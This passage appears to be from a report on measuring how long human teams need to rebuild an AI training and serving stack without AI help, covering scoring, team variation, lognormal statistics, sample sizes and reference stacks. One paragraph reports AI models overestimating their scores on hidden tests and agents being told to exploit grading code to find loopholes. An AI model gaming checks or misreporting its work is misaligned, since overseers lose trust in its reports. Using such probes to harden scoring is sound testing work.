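The tester can catch many of these faults by making each component's test depend on the components before it. In the example stack, the training code has to train a test model to its pass mark. If the team must use its own data pipeline and cluster software to do this, the run tests all three together. Post-training then has to start from that model, and the serving software has to answer questions with the finished assistant. Each step extends the integration test, so the team can find out that two parts don't fit before the end of the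 rebuild.

The drawback is that one early fault can block all later credit. A team with excellent training code might get nothing for it because its data pipeline is poor. To avoid this, the tester could supply a working replacement for the faulty part, at least for grading. The team shouldn't be able to examine the replacement, or it could learn from it. The tester would also have to record the substitution, since the team's own components would not have passed together.

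Integration tests also use time and chips. Tests on a very small model would use less of both, but they could miss faults that appear only at full size, such as the South Korean cluster's storage bottleneck.

Finally, the tester should rerun the earlier tests when time runs out. A late change to the training code could break a data pipeline that passed its test on day 25. *OSWorld 2.0* checks the final state of the computer, so it avoids crediting work that later steps have undone.

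### When teams work for points

People who know the scoring rules may choose work that earns points quickly over work that gets the system running. If writing post-training code earns as much as running it, a team short of time could write code for every part and run none of it. Its effort-weighted score would rise even though the stack was no closer to producing an assistant.

One precaution in scoring a partly finished rebuild is to base credit on hidden tests. In OWE-Bench, Cole and colleagues scored AI models on cases the models could test against and on cases they couldn't see. Scores were an average of 18 points lower on the hidden cases, and the models overestimated those scores by an average of 21 points. People may judge their own work more accurately, but a company has no reason to assume they do.

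The other is to fix the weights before the test, using estimates from people who won't take part. Changing them afterwards can reward slow work. Suppose the tester saw that the training code had taken 45 days, decided it was harder than expected, and doubled its weight from 30 to 60. The team's credit would rise from 80% to 110/130, or about 85%, because the team had been slow on a component it finished. GAO's *EVM Process* describes a similar practice in government contracts, where managers divide near-term work into packages of about four to six weeks and decide in advance how they will measure each one.

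However, weights fixed in advance can be wrong, and the tester may realise this only after months of work. The tester should then keep the original score, report a corrected one beside it, and use new weights for the next test. Otherwise people could dispute the weights whenever a result disappointed them.

It is harder to decide how much to tell the team. Starace and colleagues hide the whole tree from the agents they test, so the agents must work out what matters from the paper. A rebuild team that doesn't know the priorities might spend weeks on something the company could do without, which wouldn't happen in a real emergency. It seems best to tell the team the weights as well as the pass marks, but hide the individual leaves.

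Before the team starts, the tester can also look for ways to score points without doing the real work. Cole and colleagues told AI agents to get the highest score they could on each task without doing the intended engineering, and gave them access to the grading code. A company could do the same with its own scoring rules, since the ban on AI applies to the rebuild team and not to the people designing the test. The company could then spend a few days fixing any loophole the agents find, instead of having it spoil a three-month test.

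## How should differences between teams be handled, and how many teams are enough?

The example team took 45 days to write training code that had a 30-day target. Another team might have needed 25 days or 90. A company that has timed only one team can't tell how much of the 45 days was due to the software and how much to the people. Research on programmers gives a rough idea of how much teams could differ, and military engineers have rules for how many repairs to time before drawing a conclusion. Nobody appears to have timed several teams on the same rebuild without AI help, so the rebuild figures below are invented.

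### How far apart people are on the same task

In 1966 Grant and Sackman had twelve experienced programmers write and debug programs. They reported that the slowest took 28 times as long as the fastest to debug one of them (170 hours against 6), and people have quoted the figure ever since. *The 28:1 Grant/Sackman legend is misleading* (Prechelt, 1999) shows that much of the gap came from differences in working conditions. Half the programmers used a terminal, while the others waited two hours for the result of each run. Among programmers working the same way, the largest ratio was 14. It fell to 9.5 without the three who had written in assembly code instead of the recommended language. Dickey had already pointed out in *Programmer variability* that only eight of the twelve knew that language beforehand.

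Even the ratio of 9.5 is a poor measure of typical differences, because it compares the two most extreme people and tends to grow as more people are tested. Prechelt therefore collected times for 614 people, mostly computer science students, on 61 software tasks. A typical person in the slowest quarter of a group took two to three times as long as a typical person in the fastest quarter. The slower half usually took less than twice as long as the faster half, though the difference was larger for writing programs than for understanding or changing them. Prechelt also cites a 1984 study of 166 professional developers, which found a ratio of 1.9 between the halves.

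In most of these experiments, some people handed in work that was incomplete or wrong, so some of the short times reflect lower quality. An acceptance test for the rebuild would prevent that. The tasks also took only hours. Longer tasks in the collection showed no more variation than shorter ones, but that is weak evidence about a rebuild that takes months.

The closest thing to a comparison of rebuild teams is a Norwegian experiment. In *Variability and Reproducibility in Software Engineering*, Anda, Sjøberg and Mockus (2009) received 35 bids to build a small web-based information system and paid four of the bidders to build it independently. Each company worked from the same specification with two developers and a project manager. The researchers checked that the developers had at least three years' training and three years' experience.

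The four companies took similar lengths of time to get from start to working system. Anda and colleagues rate a result as highly reproducible if the average is at least seven times the standard deviation. Time met that standard, but reliability did not. The total number of defects found in use, weighted by severity, ranged from 10 to 31.

The similar times are encouraging, but they may partly reflect the contracts. Each company had agreed to a delivery date, and a late one could save time by testing less. If every team had been required to reach the same quality before finishing, some of the variation in defects would probably have become variation in time. Anda and colleagues also chose developers with similar experience, whereas after a real loss a company would have to use whoever was available.

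### Why a median and a 90th percentile

Many repairs are short and a few are very long. NASA's *Mean Time to Repair Predictions* explains that a technician usually swaps the broken unit for a spare, but occasionally the fault is hard to diagnose or a rusted nut won't come off.

Reliability Analytics' *Maintainability Theory* works through a military handbook's example of 46 repairs to ground electronics. The two longest repairs, of 22 and 24.5 hours, accounted for 28% of total repair time. The average was 3.6 hours, but 32 of the 46 were shorter than that.

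Engineers usually describe such times with a *lognormal distribution*, which means that the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve. If θ is the mean of the natural logarithms and σ is their standard deviation, then

median = e^θ

mean = e^(θ + σ²/2)

90th percentile = e^(θ + 1.28σ)

Here σ is the *log-scale spread*, which measures how much times differ by ratio. For the 46 repairs, σ is about 1.11. The fitted median is 1.9 hours, the mean is 3.6 hours and the 90th percentile is about 8.1 hours. If σ were 0.5, the 90th percentile would be 1.9 times the median and the mean would be only 13% above it.

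Half of all teams would finish a human rebuild in less than the median time. Only one team in ten would take longer than the 90th percentile, so a manager should be ready to wait that long. The mean is useful for budgeting many repairs, but few companies will ever pay for many rebuilds, and one very slow team can raise the mean a lot. The mean also can't be calculated directly when some teams never finish, but the Kaplan–Meier method can often still estimate the median.

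The US Department of Defense's *Maintainability Verification/Demonstration/Evaluation* (1973), a military standard for timing repairs, adopted the lognormal distribution because it fitted extensive field data. It says the fit may be poor for equipment that diagnoses many of its own faults. Times for software tasks can also depart from a lognormal distribution. Prechelt found one group whose times seemed to have two peaks, perhaps because people had chosen two different methods.

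*Empirical Software Engineering Vignettes* (2022) discusses another set of programming times, which has an even longer tail than the lognormal distribution predicts. Java programmers took between 3.8 and 63 hours on the same task. The 75th percentile was 2.55 times the 25th, which implies a log-scale spread of 0.69, but the 90th percentile was 3.7 times the median, which implies a spread of 1.02. An estimate of the 90th percentile based on the middle half of the data would therefore have been too low.

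The log-scale spread makes it possible to compare these results with repair times and with Raff's attempts to reproduce machine learning papers.

| Times compared | Reported result | Implied log-scale spread |
|---|---|---|
| Four companies building one system (Anda and colleagues) | Standard deviation at most a seventh of the mean | 0.14 or less |
| Different people on one software task (Prechelt) | Standard deviation about half the mean | About 0.47 |
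| Java programmers on one task | 75th percentile 2.55 times the 25th | 0.69 |
| Repairs to military equipment (Department of Defense) | Log variance (σ²) of 0.5 to 1.3 | 0.71 to 1.14 |
| One person reproducing 90 papers (Raff) | Mean 218.8 days, median 53.5 | 1.68 |

The companies and programmers each did the same task as their peers, whereas the military and Raff figures cover many different tasks and have a larger spread. A company that gave each team a different component would therefore probably learn more about the components than about the teams.

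### Separating the team from the component

A standard statistical model splits the logarithm of each time into three parts:

log(time) = component effect + team effect + residual

The component effect is how long the component takes a typical team. The team effect is how much faster or slower a particular team is across all components. The residual is everything else, such as a lucky guess, an illness, or a team member who happens to know that component well. The model adds these effects as logarithms, so they multiply the times themselves. A team that is 20% slower than typical is expected to take 12 days on a component that takes a typical team 10 days, and 36 days on one that takes a typical team 30.

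Estimating these effects requires at least some components that more than one team has built. Suppose Team A builds a text filter in three days, Team B builds a job restarter in six, and Team C builds a model server in 20. Team C could be slow, or the server could be hard to build. If every team builds every component, the results might look like this:

| | Text filter | Job restarter | Model server | Geometric mean |
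|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 3 days | 8 days | 12 days | 6.6 days |
| Team B | 4 days | 6 days | 18 days | 7.6 days |
| Team C | 6 days | 12 days | 20 days | 11.3 days |
| **Geometric mean** | **4.2 days** | **8.3 days** | **16.3 days** | **8.3 days** |

The server takes about twice as long as a typical component here (16.3 ÷ 8.3). Team C takes about 1.37 times as long as a typical team (11.3 ÷ 8.3, using unrounded figures). The model therefore predicts that Team C will need 16.3 × 1.37 = 22.3 days for the server. The team actually took 20 days, so its residual is a factor of 0.90.

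The tester can judge the differences between teams against the spread of the residuals, which is about 0.20 on a log scale across all nine results. Team C took 71% longer than Team A overall, with a 95% confidence interval of 8% to 170% longer. Team B took 14% longer than Team A, but the interval runs from 28% shorter to 81% longer, so the tester shouldn't rank Teams A and B.

A table of averages can also hide useful details. In *Mastering Variation in Human Studies*, Siegmund, Peitek and colleagues recommend analysing individual tasks and participants as well as totals. In the example, Team B built the job restarter fastest, which would matter to a company that needed one quickly.

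Not every team has to build every component. If Teams A and B share one component and Teams B and C share another, the model can still compare A with C, though less precisely. The model also assumes that a slow team is slow by about the same ratio on every component. That would be wrong for a team of serving specialists, whose advantage on the serving component would appear as a large residual.

### How military engineers time repairs

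Before the US armed forces accept a new radar or aircraft, they may want proof that technicians can repair it quickly. The 1973 standard explains how to run the test for this, called a *maintainability demonstration*.

When too few faults occur naturally, the contractor lists the possible repairs, with an estimated time and failure rate for each. Similar repairs are grouped, and groups with more frequent failures supply more of the repairs in the demonstration. The contractor draws up a pool of at least four times as many repairs as required. The test team chooses from this pool just before the demonstration, so nobody can rehearse the exact repairs.

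The test team checks that the equipment works and then, out of the technician's sight, plants a fault, for example by fitting a failed part or disconnecting a wire. The team must also hide the spare parts and tools needed for the repair, because a replacement power supply left on a bench would reveal the fault. After the repair, the team checks that the equipment works again. It records delays separately and doesn't count time spent fetching tools unless the equipment's design caused the delay.

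Much of this would suit a human rebuild. A tester could plant faults in the cluster software or delete parts of the data pipeline, and draw the tasks from a large pool at the last moment. Nobody knows how often each part of an AI stack would need rebuilding by hand, so the effort weights used for partial credit are a reasonable substitute for failure rates.

The standard's rule for inadequate manuals shouldn't apply to timed rebuilds. Under that rule, the test team stops the clock, discards the time, corrects the manual and repeats the repair. This is fair to a contractor whose manual is still being improved, but a company rebuilding its stack would have to work with the documents it had, so time lost to poor ones should count.

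The Department of Defense later kept the statistical tests in its handbook *Designing and Developing Maintainable Products and Systems* (1997), which it describes as guidance only. SARS's *Maintainability Demonstration Plans*, part of a British manual for defence engineers, reprints the tests. It adds that testers can induce the same failure in different ways, some of which produce symptoms that are harder to detect, so the same repair could take longer. A tester who planted the same fault in different ways for two teams might therefore make one team look slower.

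### How many repairs the tests require

The best-known of the tests concerns the mean repair time. The buyer and contractor agree on a desired mean, μ₀, and a worse mean, μ₁, that the buyer wants to reject. They also accept two risks: α is the chance of failing equipment whose mean is really μ₀, and β is the chance of passing equipment whose mean is really μ₁. If repair times are lognormal, the required number of repairs is

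n = (Zα × μ₀ + Zβ × μ₁)² ÷ (μ₁ − μ₀)² × (e^(σ²) − 1)

Here σ² is the log variance (the square of the log-scale spread), and Zα and Zβ are values from the bell curve, each equal to 1.65 for a 5% risk.

In the standard's example, the desired mean is 30 minutes, the unacceptable mean is 45, both risks are 5%, and the log variance is 0.6:

n = (1.65 × 30 + 1.65 × 45)² ÷ 15² × (e^0.6 − 1) = 56

If the 56 repairs vary about as much as expected, the equipment passes if they take 36 minutes or less on average. Equipment with a true mean repair time of 40 minutes would still have a 21% chance of passing.

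The answer depends on the ratio of the two means and not on the unit of time. Telling a mean of 60 days from one of 90 also takes 56 repairs. Larger ratios need far fewer:

| Unacceptable mean ÷ desired mean | Log variance 0.5 | Log variance 0.6 | Log variance 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 45 | 56 | 182 |
| 2 | 16 | 21 | 66 |
| 3 | 8 | 9 | 30 |

The smallest figures are unreliable because the formula relies on the sample average following a bell curve, which is roughly true for large samples but not for nine lopsided repair times. The 1973 standard sets a minimum sample of 30 for this test. The tester also has to estimate σ² before the test begins, and the standard recommends a deliberately high estimate. A tester who assumed σ² was 0.5 when it was actually 1.3 would plan a quarter of the repairs needed.

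Testing a high percentile takes even more repairs. To tell a 95th percentile of 1.5 hours from one of two hours, with 10% risks and a log variance of 1, the standard requires 187 repairs. Its formula gives 80 for the same comparison of medians. This is a problem for human rebuilds because the slow results that matter most to planners need the largest samples.

Another test in the standard makes no assumption about the distribution. It suits human rebuilds better in one respect, because the tester only counts how many repairs exceed a time limit and can stop each one when it reaches that limit. In the example, it is acceptable for half of all repairs to take longer than 30 minutes, but not for three-quarters to do so. With 10% risks, the test requires 23 repairs, and the equipment passes if no more than 14 exceed the limit. A repair of 31 minutes counts the same as one of 31 hours, so this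 test can't estimate a median or a 90th percentile.

If each attempt to rebuild a whole stack took 85 days and the attempts ran one after another, 23 would take more than five years and 56 would take 13. That many attempts is practical only for short tests of individual components.

### What two or three rebuilds can show

Three successful rebuilds out of three are weak evidence for a 100% success rate. If a fraction p of similar teams would finish within the limit, the chance that n independently chosen teams all do so is pⁿ. If all n teams succeed, a tester can therefore claim with 95% confidence only that the success rate is at least 0.05^(1/n), which is about 37% for three teams.

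| Rebuilds, all within the limit | Share of similar teams that would succeed, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | At least 5% |
| 2 | At least 22% |
| 3 | At least 37% |
| 5 | At least 55% |
| 29 | At least 90% |

Each team's actual time gives more information than just whether it passed. Suppose three separate teams take 70, 85 and 120 days. Whatever the distribution of times, there is a 75% chance that the true median will fall between the fastest and slowest of three teams. So the developer can say with 75% confidence that the median is between 70 and 120 days.

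If rebuild times are lognormal, their geometric mean of 89 days estimates the median, with a 95% confidence interval of 45 to 176 days. Under the same assumption, another team could take anywhere from 23 to 347 days. That range is too wide to be much help in choosing between a target of 80 days and one of 100.

A generous target is much easier to test. In the earlier case of a company that distrusted its best model, the longest acceptable rebuild was 275 days. From the same three results, the developer can predict with 95% confidence that the next team will finish within about 224 days, which leaves a margin of about seven weeks. This prediction relies heavily on the lognormal assumption and on the next team resembling the others. If rebuild times had a longer tail than a lognormal distribution, as the Java programmers' times did, the correct upper bound could be well over 275 days.

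Three results can also agree closely by chance. If three teams took 84, 85 and 86 days, the calculated interval would be far too narrow. A safer approach is to take the log-scale spread from other evidence, such as the roughly 0.5 that Prechelt's data suggest for people doing the same task. With that spread, the first set of results gives a median between 51 and 157 days, and the median for the nearly identical times would still be uncertain by a factor of 1.76 either way.

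Three rebuilds can be enough to show that people could finish with plenty of time to spare, but they are too few to support a close comparison with a target or a ranking of two companies.

### When more component tests help

Short component tests can produce dozens of results with the resources needed for one rebuild. But results from the same team aren't independent, because a slow team tends to be slow each time. Running more tests with the same teams averages out the residuals but not the team effect.

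The table below shows how much this matters to a company that wants to know the typical time for a wider group of possible teams. It assumes a total log-scale spread of 0.5 on any one component, split between team effects and residuals in two ways. The "large team effect" column uses a spread of 0.4 for team effects and 0.3 for residuals, and the "small team effect" column reverses those figures. An uncertainty of 1.76 means that an estimate of 10 days could plausibly represent anything from 5.7 to 17.6 days.

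| Teams | Component tests for each team | Total tests | Uncertainty, large team effect | Uncertainty, small team effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 1.76 | 1.76 |
| 3 | 5 | 15 | 1.61 | 1.48 |
| 3 | 20 | 60 | 1.58 | 1.43 |
| 9 | 5 | 45 | 1.32 | 1.26 |
| 15 | 1 | 15 | 1.29 | 1.29 |

With 15 tests, testing 15 teams once each is better than testing three teams five times each. Going from 15 tests to 60 with the same three teams barely helps. These comparisons assume that the tester already knows how much results vary between teams and between repeated tests of the same team. Three teams are far too few to measure the variation between teams, since the 95% confidence interval for a standard deviation based on three values runs from about half the estimate to more than six times it.

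The same problem applies to the military sample sizes. Suppose four teams each make 14 repairs, and the variance of log repair time is 0.6, of which 0.16 comes from differences between teams. The 56 repairs would then give only about as much information as 13 independent ones about the typical time across all possible teams.

Many companies, however, will have only one or two groups who could do the work. Such a company needs to know how long its own team would take, so it has no reason to treat the team effect as an error. Component tests are most valuable in this case. Twenty of them with one team would estimate that team's typical speed to within a factor of about 1.14 if residuals have a spread of 0.3, or 1.19 if they have a spread of 0.4. The result would not apply to another company's team, and it could change if a key engineer left.

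Testers also can't simply add up component tests to predict a full rebuild. The longest chain in the example stack has components planned at 20, 30, 25 and 10 days. If each component's time has a log-scale spread of 0.5 and the delays are unrelated, fast components can offset slow ones, and the 90th percentile for the total is about 132 days. If all the variation comes from the team effect, the components run late together, and the 90th percentile is about 161 days. In that case, a tester who ignored the team effect would underestimate the 90th percentile by almost a month. Neither figure includes the time needed to make the components work together.

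For a company that can afford both, the most useful combination is probably many short component tests and an occasional full rebuild. The component tests show where people are slow, and the full rebuild shows how much time they spend on work that isn't part of any single component.

### Team size and selection

Two teams of different sizes aren't doing quite the same test, even on the same component. If five people split the work into shares that typically take 10 days each, the team has to wait for its slowest member. With a log-scale spread of 0.5 between people, that wait would typically be 17.6 days. Ten people with five-day shares would typically finish in 10.6 days, so doubling the team would cut the time by about 40% rather than half. People who finish early can help the others, which shortens the wait, but new members also need someone to explain the work to them.

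Larger teams may also differ less from one another. In a team of ten, a few fast people and a few slow ones partly cancel out, so the spread among individual programmers could overstate the spread among teams. But if only one engineer in the company understands the cluster software, the team that includes that person could be several times faster than any other.

It is safest to fix the team size before testing, as Anda and colleagues did, because nobody can reliably convert a result for one team size into a result for another. In a maintainability demonstration, each repair must likewise use the prescribed number of people with the prescribed skills. Under the standard, time spent waiting to help counts toward total person-hours only if the wait prevents other useful work, which is a sensible rule.

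The choice of participants can distort the results more than the number of teams. A company that wants a good score could send only its best engineers. The military standard avoids this by requiring technicians with the usual training and skill for the job. A company could list everyone qualified to take part and assign people to teams at random, perhaps making sure each team includes someone who knows the data pipeline. The tester should also record who declined, since people who doubt their ability to work without AI may be the most likely to refuse.

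### A team can be new to a task only once

Anda and colleagues point out that a team would gain experience from one project to the next even if the projects were identical. A second rebuild by the same people therefore measures how fast they can repeat the work, and averaging its time with the first would show neither how long a first rebuild takes nor how long a repeat takes.

The military standard deals with this by normally using each selected repair only once. A human rebuild runs out of new tasks much faster, because anyone who rebuilds a whole stack becomes familiar with all of it. A company with 20 qualified engineers can form only three separate six-person teams, so after three full rebuilds only two engineers will still be new to the task. A component test makes engineers familiar with far less of the stack, so a team that has rebuilt the text filter is still new to the serving software.

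Some learning carries over even between different components. People get used to working without an AI assistant, find their way around the documents, and learn who on the team is good at what. If every team began with the data pipeline and ended with the serving software, the serving software would look easier than it is. The tester can rotate the order:

| | First test | Second test | Third test |
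|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | Text filter | Job restarter | Model server |
| Team B | Job restarter | Model server | Text filter |
| Team C | Model server | Text filter | Job restarter |

Each component now appears once in every position, so practice helps all three about equally. The tester can estimate how much faster teams become with practice by adding a fourth part to the model for the order of the tests. Three teams are too few to do this well, because they would leave very little information for estimating the residuals. It becomes reasonable with six or nine teams.

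Another option is a new version of the same task, such as a different fault in the same scheduler. The versions must be equally hard, or the tester could mistake an easier fault for learning. If half the teams start with one version and half with the other, the tester can compare the versions among people who are equally new to the task.

Stopping one team from helping the next is harder. Engineers talk to each other, and a team that has spent three months rebuilding the stack will probably have written the best instructions the company has. Hiding those instructions would keep the task new for the next team but leave the company less prepared for a real loss. It is better to add them to the company's documents and record that the next team started from a different state.

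## How could one tell whether human rebuild times are getting longer?

A company that repeats its rebuild tests every year will want to know whether the times are rising. Software engineers have long tried to learn something similar from their repair times, and many now think it can't be done. Their objections matter for rebuild tests, which would produce far fewer results than ordinary outages do.

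### The case against repair-time trends

Davidovič, an engineer at Google, used simulations in *Incident Metrics in SRE* (2021) to check whether average repair times could reveal an improvement. The simulations used outage records from three companies. Each one drew two groups of incidents at random, shortened the repair times in one group by 10%, and compared the averages.

The shortened group should have had the lower average, but it didn't in 38% of simulations for Company A, 40% for Company B and 20% for Company C, according to figures Arnott quotes in *What are MTTx Metrics Good For?*. Company C probably had a lower failure rate because it had more incidents. It had 609 in 2019, compared with 173 for A and 103 for B, according to Nash's slides, *The Scary Truth About Incident Metrics* (2022). Davidovič also ran simulations in which nothing improved, and many of them still showed a much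 longer or shorter average.

Courtney Nash runs the Verica Open Incident Database (VOID), a public collection of incident reports. Nash (2022), in *Rethinking Reliability*, describes repeating the experiment with about 7,000 incidents from nine or ten companies. About a third of the time, the average duration rose even though the researchers had shortened half the incidents. Nash also found almost no relationship between an incident's length and its severity. One company's figures looked terrible for a quarter because of a 116-hour log update that hardly worried anyone there. In its summary of the 2022 findings, Verica recommended retiring MTTR.

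Lorin Hochstein goes further in the blog post *MTTR* (Surfing Complexity, 2024), arguing that trends in MTTR carry no useful information. He believes that incident durations follow a power law, a distribution in which a few enormous values can dominate the average however much data there is. To show the effect, he simulated incidents with a true mean of 15 minutes and averaged them in batches of 25, each representing a month. In the first year, the average was under 5 minutes for two months, jumped to about 12, improved steadily until month eight, and got much worse in month twelve. These changes were all due to chance, because every batch came from the same distribution.

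The argument over MTTR continues. A keynote speaker at SREcon Americas 2026, a conference for reliability engineers, revived it as a measure. In Google's *This is Fine! with Colette Alexander and Clint Byrum* (2026), recorded at the conference, both guests object, and Byrum says Davidovič discredited the measure years earlier.

### Large changes are visible and small ones are not

Benninghoff (2025), in *Measuring Incident Duration*, agrees that the mean is misleading but thinks giving up on durations is a mistake. He simulated incident durations from a lognormal distribution resembling Company B's, with a median of about 70 minutes and a log-scale spread of 1.25. He then used a t-test, which checks whether two averages differ by more than chance would easily explain, to compare the logarithms of the durations.

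| Real reduction | Incidents in each group | Simulations that detected it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 9% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 47% |
| 10% | 2,000 | 76% |
| 10% | 4,000 | 96% |
| 25% | 100 | 38% |
| 50% | 100 | 97% |

A company with 100 incidents a year would need 80 years to collect two groups of 4,000, but two years would be enough to detect a halving.

Benninghoff assumed a lognormal distribution in the simulation, so his results can't show that real incidents follow one. He notes that the VOID's 2022 report found the pattern at some organisations but not others. But a lognormal distribution is extreme enough to explain Davidovič's results. With lognormal times, Company B's spread and about 50 incidents in each group, a 10% improvement in the average would not show up about 39% of the time, almost exactly the rate Davidovič found.

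Hochstein's example is a strong argument against using the mean, but a much weaker one against measuring time. He acknowledges that he offers no evidence for a power law, and his made-up distribution is extreme, with about 62% of incidents lasting a single minute. Even if times do follow a power law, taking logarithms removes most of the difficulty. The logarithms have a finite spread, so their average settles down as data accumulate, even when the average of the times themselves doesn't.

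His second statistical objection, in Surfing Complexity's *TTR* (2024), cites the statistician W. Edwards Deming, who held that averages don't help improve a process unless it is under statistical control, meaning that its results stay within limits calculated from their own variation. Surfing Complexity's *Fun with incident data and statistical process control* applies such limits to 591 incidents that the internet company Cloudflare reported in 2025, and several lasted far longer than the upper limit. But standard control limits suit roughly symmetrical data. If all 591 times came from one unchanging lognormal distribution with a spread of 1.25, about 20 of them would still fall above the upper limit on the usual chart for single measurements. The long incidents therefore don't show that Cloudflare's repair process was unpredictable.

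A harder objection to answer is that incidents aren't alike. Hochstein quotes the engineer John Allspaw, who points out that a long repair time could mean either a complex incident handled well or a simple one handled poorly. Allspaw had once praised MTTR in a Kitchen Soap post, *MTTR is more important than MTBF (for most types of F)*, but in 2017 he added an update saying that incidents are not comparable enough to average. Better statistics can't fix this. If a company's faults become harder each year, its repair times will lengthen even if its engineers are improving.

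Rebuild tests have an advantage here because the tester chooses the task. Mean time to repair (MTTR) began in manufacturing. Dark Reading's *Mean Time to Repair No Longer Serves as a Useful Security Metric* explains that the devices there were simple and predictable enough for fairly consistent estimates. A company that sets the same rebuild every year gets much of that consistency.

### How many rebuilds a comparison needs

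The number of rebuilds needed in each period depends on how much times vary and how large a change the company wants to detect. O’Keeffe, Ambler and Barber (2017), in *Sample size calculations based on a difference in medians*, give the standard formula for comparing two sets of lognormal times. If both periods have the same spread, it becomes

n = 2σ² × 7.85 ÷ (ln r)²

Here n is the number of rebuilds in each period, σ is the log-scale spread, and r is the ratio of the new median to the old one. The 7.85 is (1.960 + 0.842)², using two bell-curve values listed in *Statistical primer*. These values give the test an 80% chance of detecting a real change by a factor of r and a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed.

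To detect a doubling with a spread of 1.25, a company would need

n = 2 × 1.25² × 7.85 ÷ 0.693² = 51

rebuilds in each period. The formula gives about 2,200 for a 10% reduction, well below Benninghoff's 4,000, because he wanted a 95% chance of success.

The spread of 1.25 covers outages of every kind, and rebuilds of similar components should vary less. If differences between teams contribute a spread of 0.5 and differences in task difficulty contribute 0.4, the combined spread is √(0.5² + 0.4²) = 0.64, and detecting a doubling takes about 13 rebuilds in each period. If every team gets the same task, the spread is 0.5 and detecting a doubling takes about eight rebuilds in each period.

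| New median ÷ old median | Spread 1.25 | Spread 0.64 | Spread 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 2,700 | 708 | 432 |
| 1.25 | 493 | 129 | 79 |
| 1.5 | 149 | 39 | 24 |
| 2 | 51 | 13 | 8 |
| 3 | 20 | 5 | 3 |

The formula slightly underestimates the sample size needed when groups are small, so O'Keeffe and colleagues suggest adding one or two rebuilds to each group. The figures also assume that a different team does each rebuild.

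A company may know its median and standard deviation only in days. O'Keeffe and colleagues show how to convert them:

σ² = ln(½ + √(¼ + s²/m²))

where m is the median and s is the standard deviation. A median of 60 days and a standard deviation of 40 give a log-scale spread of 0.54.

Choosing r is a matter of judgement. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, advise using the smallest difference that would matter rather than the one found in a small pilot. For a rebuild, the recovery target provides that difference. A company with a 275-day limit and a typical rebuild time of 85 days would still meet the limit if that time tripled. If its typical time were already 200 days, a rise of 38% would reach the limit, and detecting that rise would take about 39 teams in each period even with a spread of 0.5.

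The usual error rates are also open to question. Naqvi and colleagues trace them to the psychologist Jacob Cohen, who suggested treating a false alarm as about four times as serious as a missed effect. That seems backwards for a company worried about losing the ability to rebuild, since a false alarm might lead only to some unnecessary training. Reversing the rates, to 20% for false alarms and 5% for missed changes, raises the number of rebuilds needed by only 9%.

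A sample can be large enough to detect a change but too small to measure its size precisely. If 13 rebuilds in each period had a spread of 0.64 and the median appeared to double, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the new median to the old would run from about 1.2 to 3.4. To estimate that ratio to within 25% either way, the company would need about 63 rebuilds in each period.

### Slower people or a harder stack

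Rebuild times could lengthen because the stack has grown or because people have become slower at this kind of work. A company could address the first cause by simplifying the stack or documenting it better, and the second by giving people more practice.

To tell the two apart, the tester can freeze an old stack as a *reference stack*, together with its documents and acceptance test. New teams then rebuild it each year alongside the current one. Ecologists make a similar comparison when they judge change against a relatively undisturbed site, one of the baselines that *A framework for the detection and attribution of biodiversity change* describes. Nobody appears to have published such a design for rebuild times, so the two ratios below are new:

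people factor = reference time now ÷ reference time at the start

stack factor = current-stack time now ÷ reference time now

Multiplied together, they give the total change.

Suppose a company saves a copy of its data-processing component in year 0 as the reference version and times four teams as they rebuild it. Three years later, it times four new teams as they rebuild the reference version and then the current one.

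| Test | Times for the four teams | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Reference version, year 0 | 8, 10, 12 and 16 days | 11.1 days |
| Reference version, year 3 | 12, 15, 18 and 26 days | 17.0 days |
| Current version, year 3, same teams in the same order | 30, 24, 45 and 40 days | 33.7 days |

Without the reference tests, the company would know only that its rebuild time had tripled, from 11.1 days to 33.7. The people factor is 17.0 ÷ 11.1 = 1.53 and the stack factor is 33.7 ÷ 17.0 = 1.98, so most of the increase comes from the stack.

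The stack factor is also more certain than the people factor. Each team in year 3 built both versions, so a team's slowness affected both times and largely cancels out in the ratio. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.29 to 3.04. The people factor compares different teams, and its interval runs from 0.89 to 2.62. The company can therefore conclude that the stack has become harder to rebuild, but not that its people have become slower. *Analyzing lognormal data* recommends reporting such comparisons as ratios, because a difference in days makes little sense for times that vary by multiples.

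The reference version should come first every year, because if the order varied, the effect of practice could look like a change in skill. But this order means that practice makes the current version look somewhat easier than it is, so the stack factor of 1.98 is probably too low.

Other results would have other meanings. In each of these cases, the reference version took ten days in year 0.

| Reference, year 3 | Current, year 3 | People factor | Stack factor | Most likely explanation |
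|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 10 days | 1 | 1 | Little has changed |
| 10 days | 20 days | 1 | 2 | The stack is harder to rebuild |
| 20 days | 20 days | 2 | 1 | People are slower |
| 20 days | 10 days | 2 | 0.5 | A simpler stack is hiding slower people |
| 5 days | 20 days | 0.5 | 4 | Faster people are hiding part of a much harder stack |

A company would most easily miss the fourth case, because its current rebuild time hasn't changed. This case also has a less worrying explanation, which is that engineers in year 3 may be as capable as their predecessors but unfamiliar with methods the company has stopped using. This becomes more likely the longer the reference stack stays in use.

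The company can deal with this by freezing a second reference stack after, say, three years. It times new teams on both stacks for a year, then retires the older one and multiplies together the changes measured on each. If people took 1.2 times as long on the first stack by year 3, and 1.3 times as long on the second between years 3 and 6, the combined people factor is 1.56. Statisticians do something similar when they replace outdated products in a price index. Each replacement adds some error, so it is best not to change the reference stack every year.

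The stack factor is also ambiguous, since code can be hard to rebuild because it is large and complicated or because AI wrote it and nobody on the staff ever understood it. Comparing staff with contractors who have seen neither the old version nor the current one can help separate these causes. If staff rebuilt the old version in half the contractors' time but take as long as the contractors on the current one, the company has lost its familiarity with its own software. If both groups have slowed by the same ratio, the software is probably harder to rebuild.

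### What else could change the times

A frozen stack still depends on outside hardware and software. By year 5, the chip maker may have stopped supporting the old drivers, and a download that the instructions require may have disappeared. The team would then spend days on problems unrelated to its skill. The tester can prevent much of this by storing a working copy of the reference stack and running it before each year's test. If the copy fails, the tester has to fix the environment before the timed test starts. Any speed requirement should be relative to the stored copy's speed on the same machines, since newer chips could make even inefficient software fast enough to pass. Components that run on ordinary processors, such as text filters and job schedulers, should stay usable longer than software written for a particular GPU.

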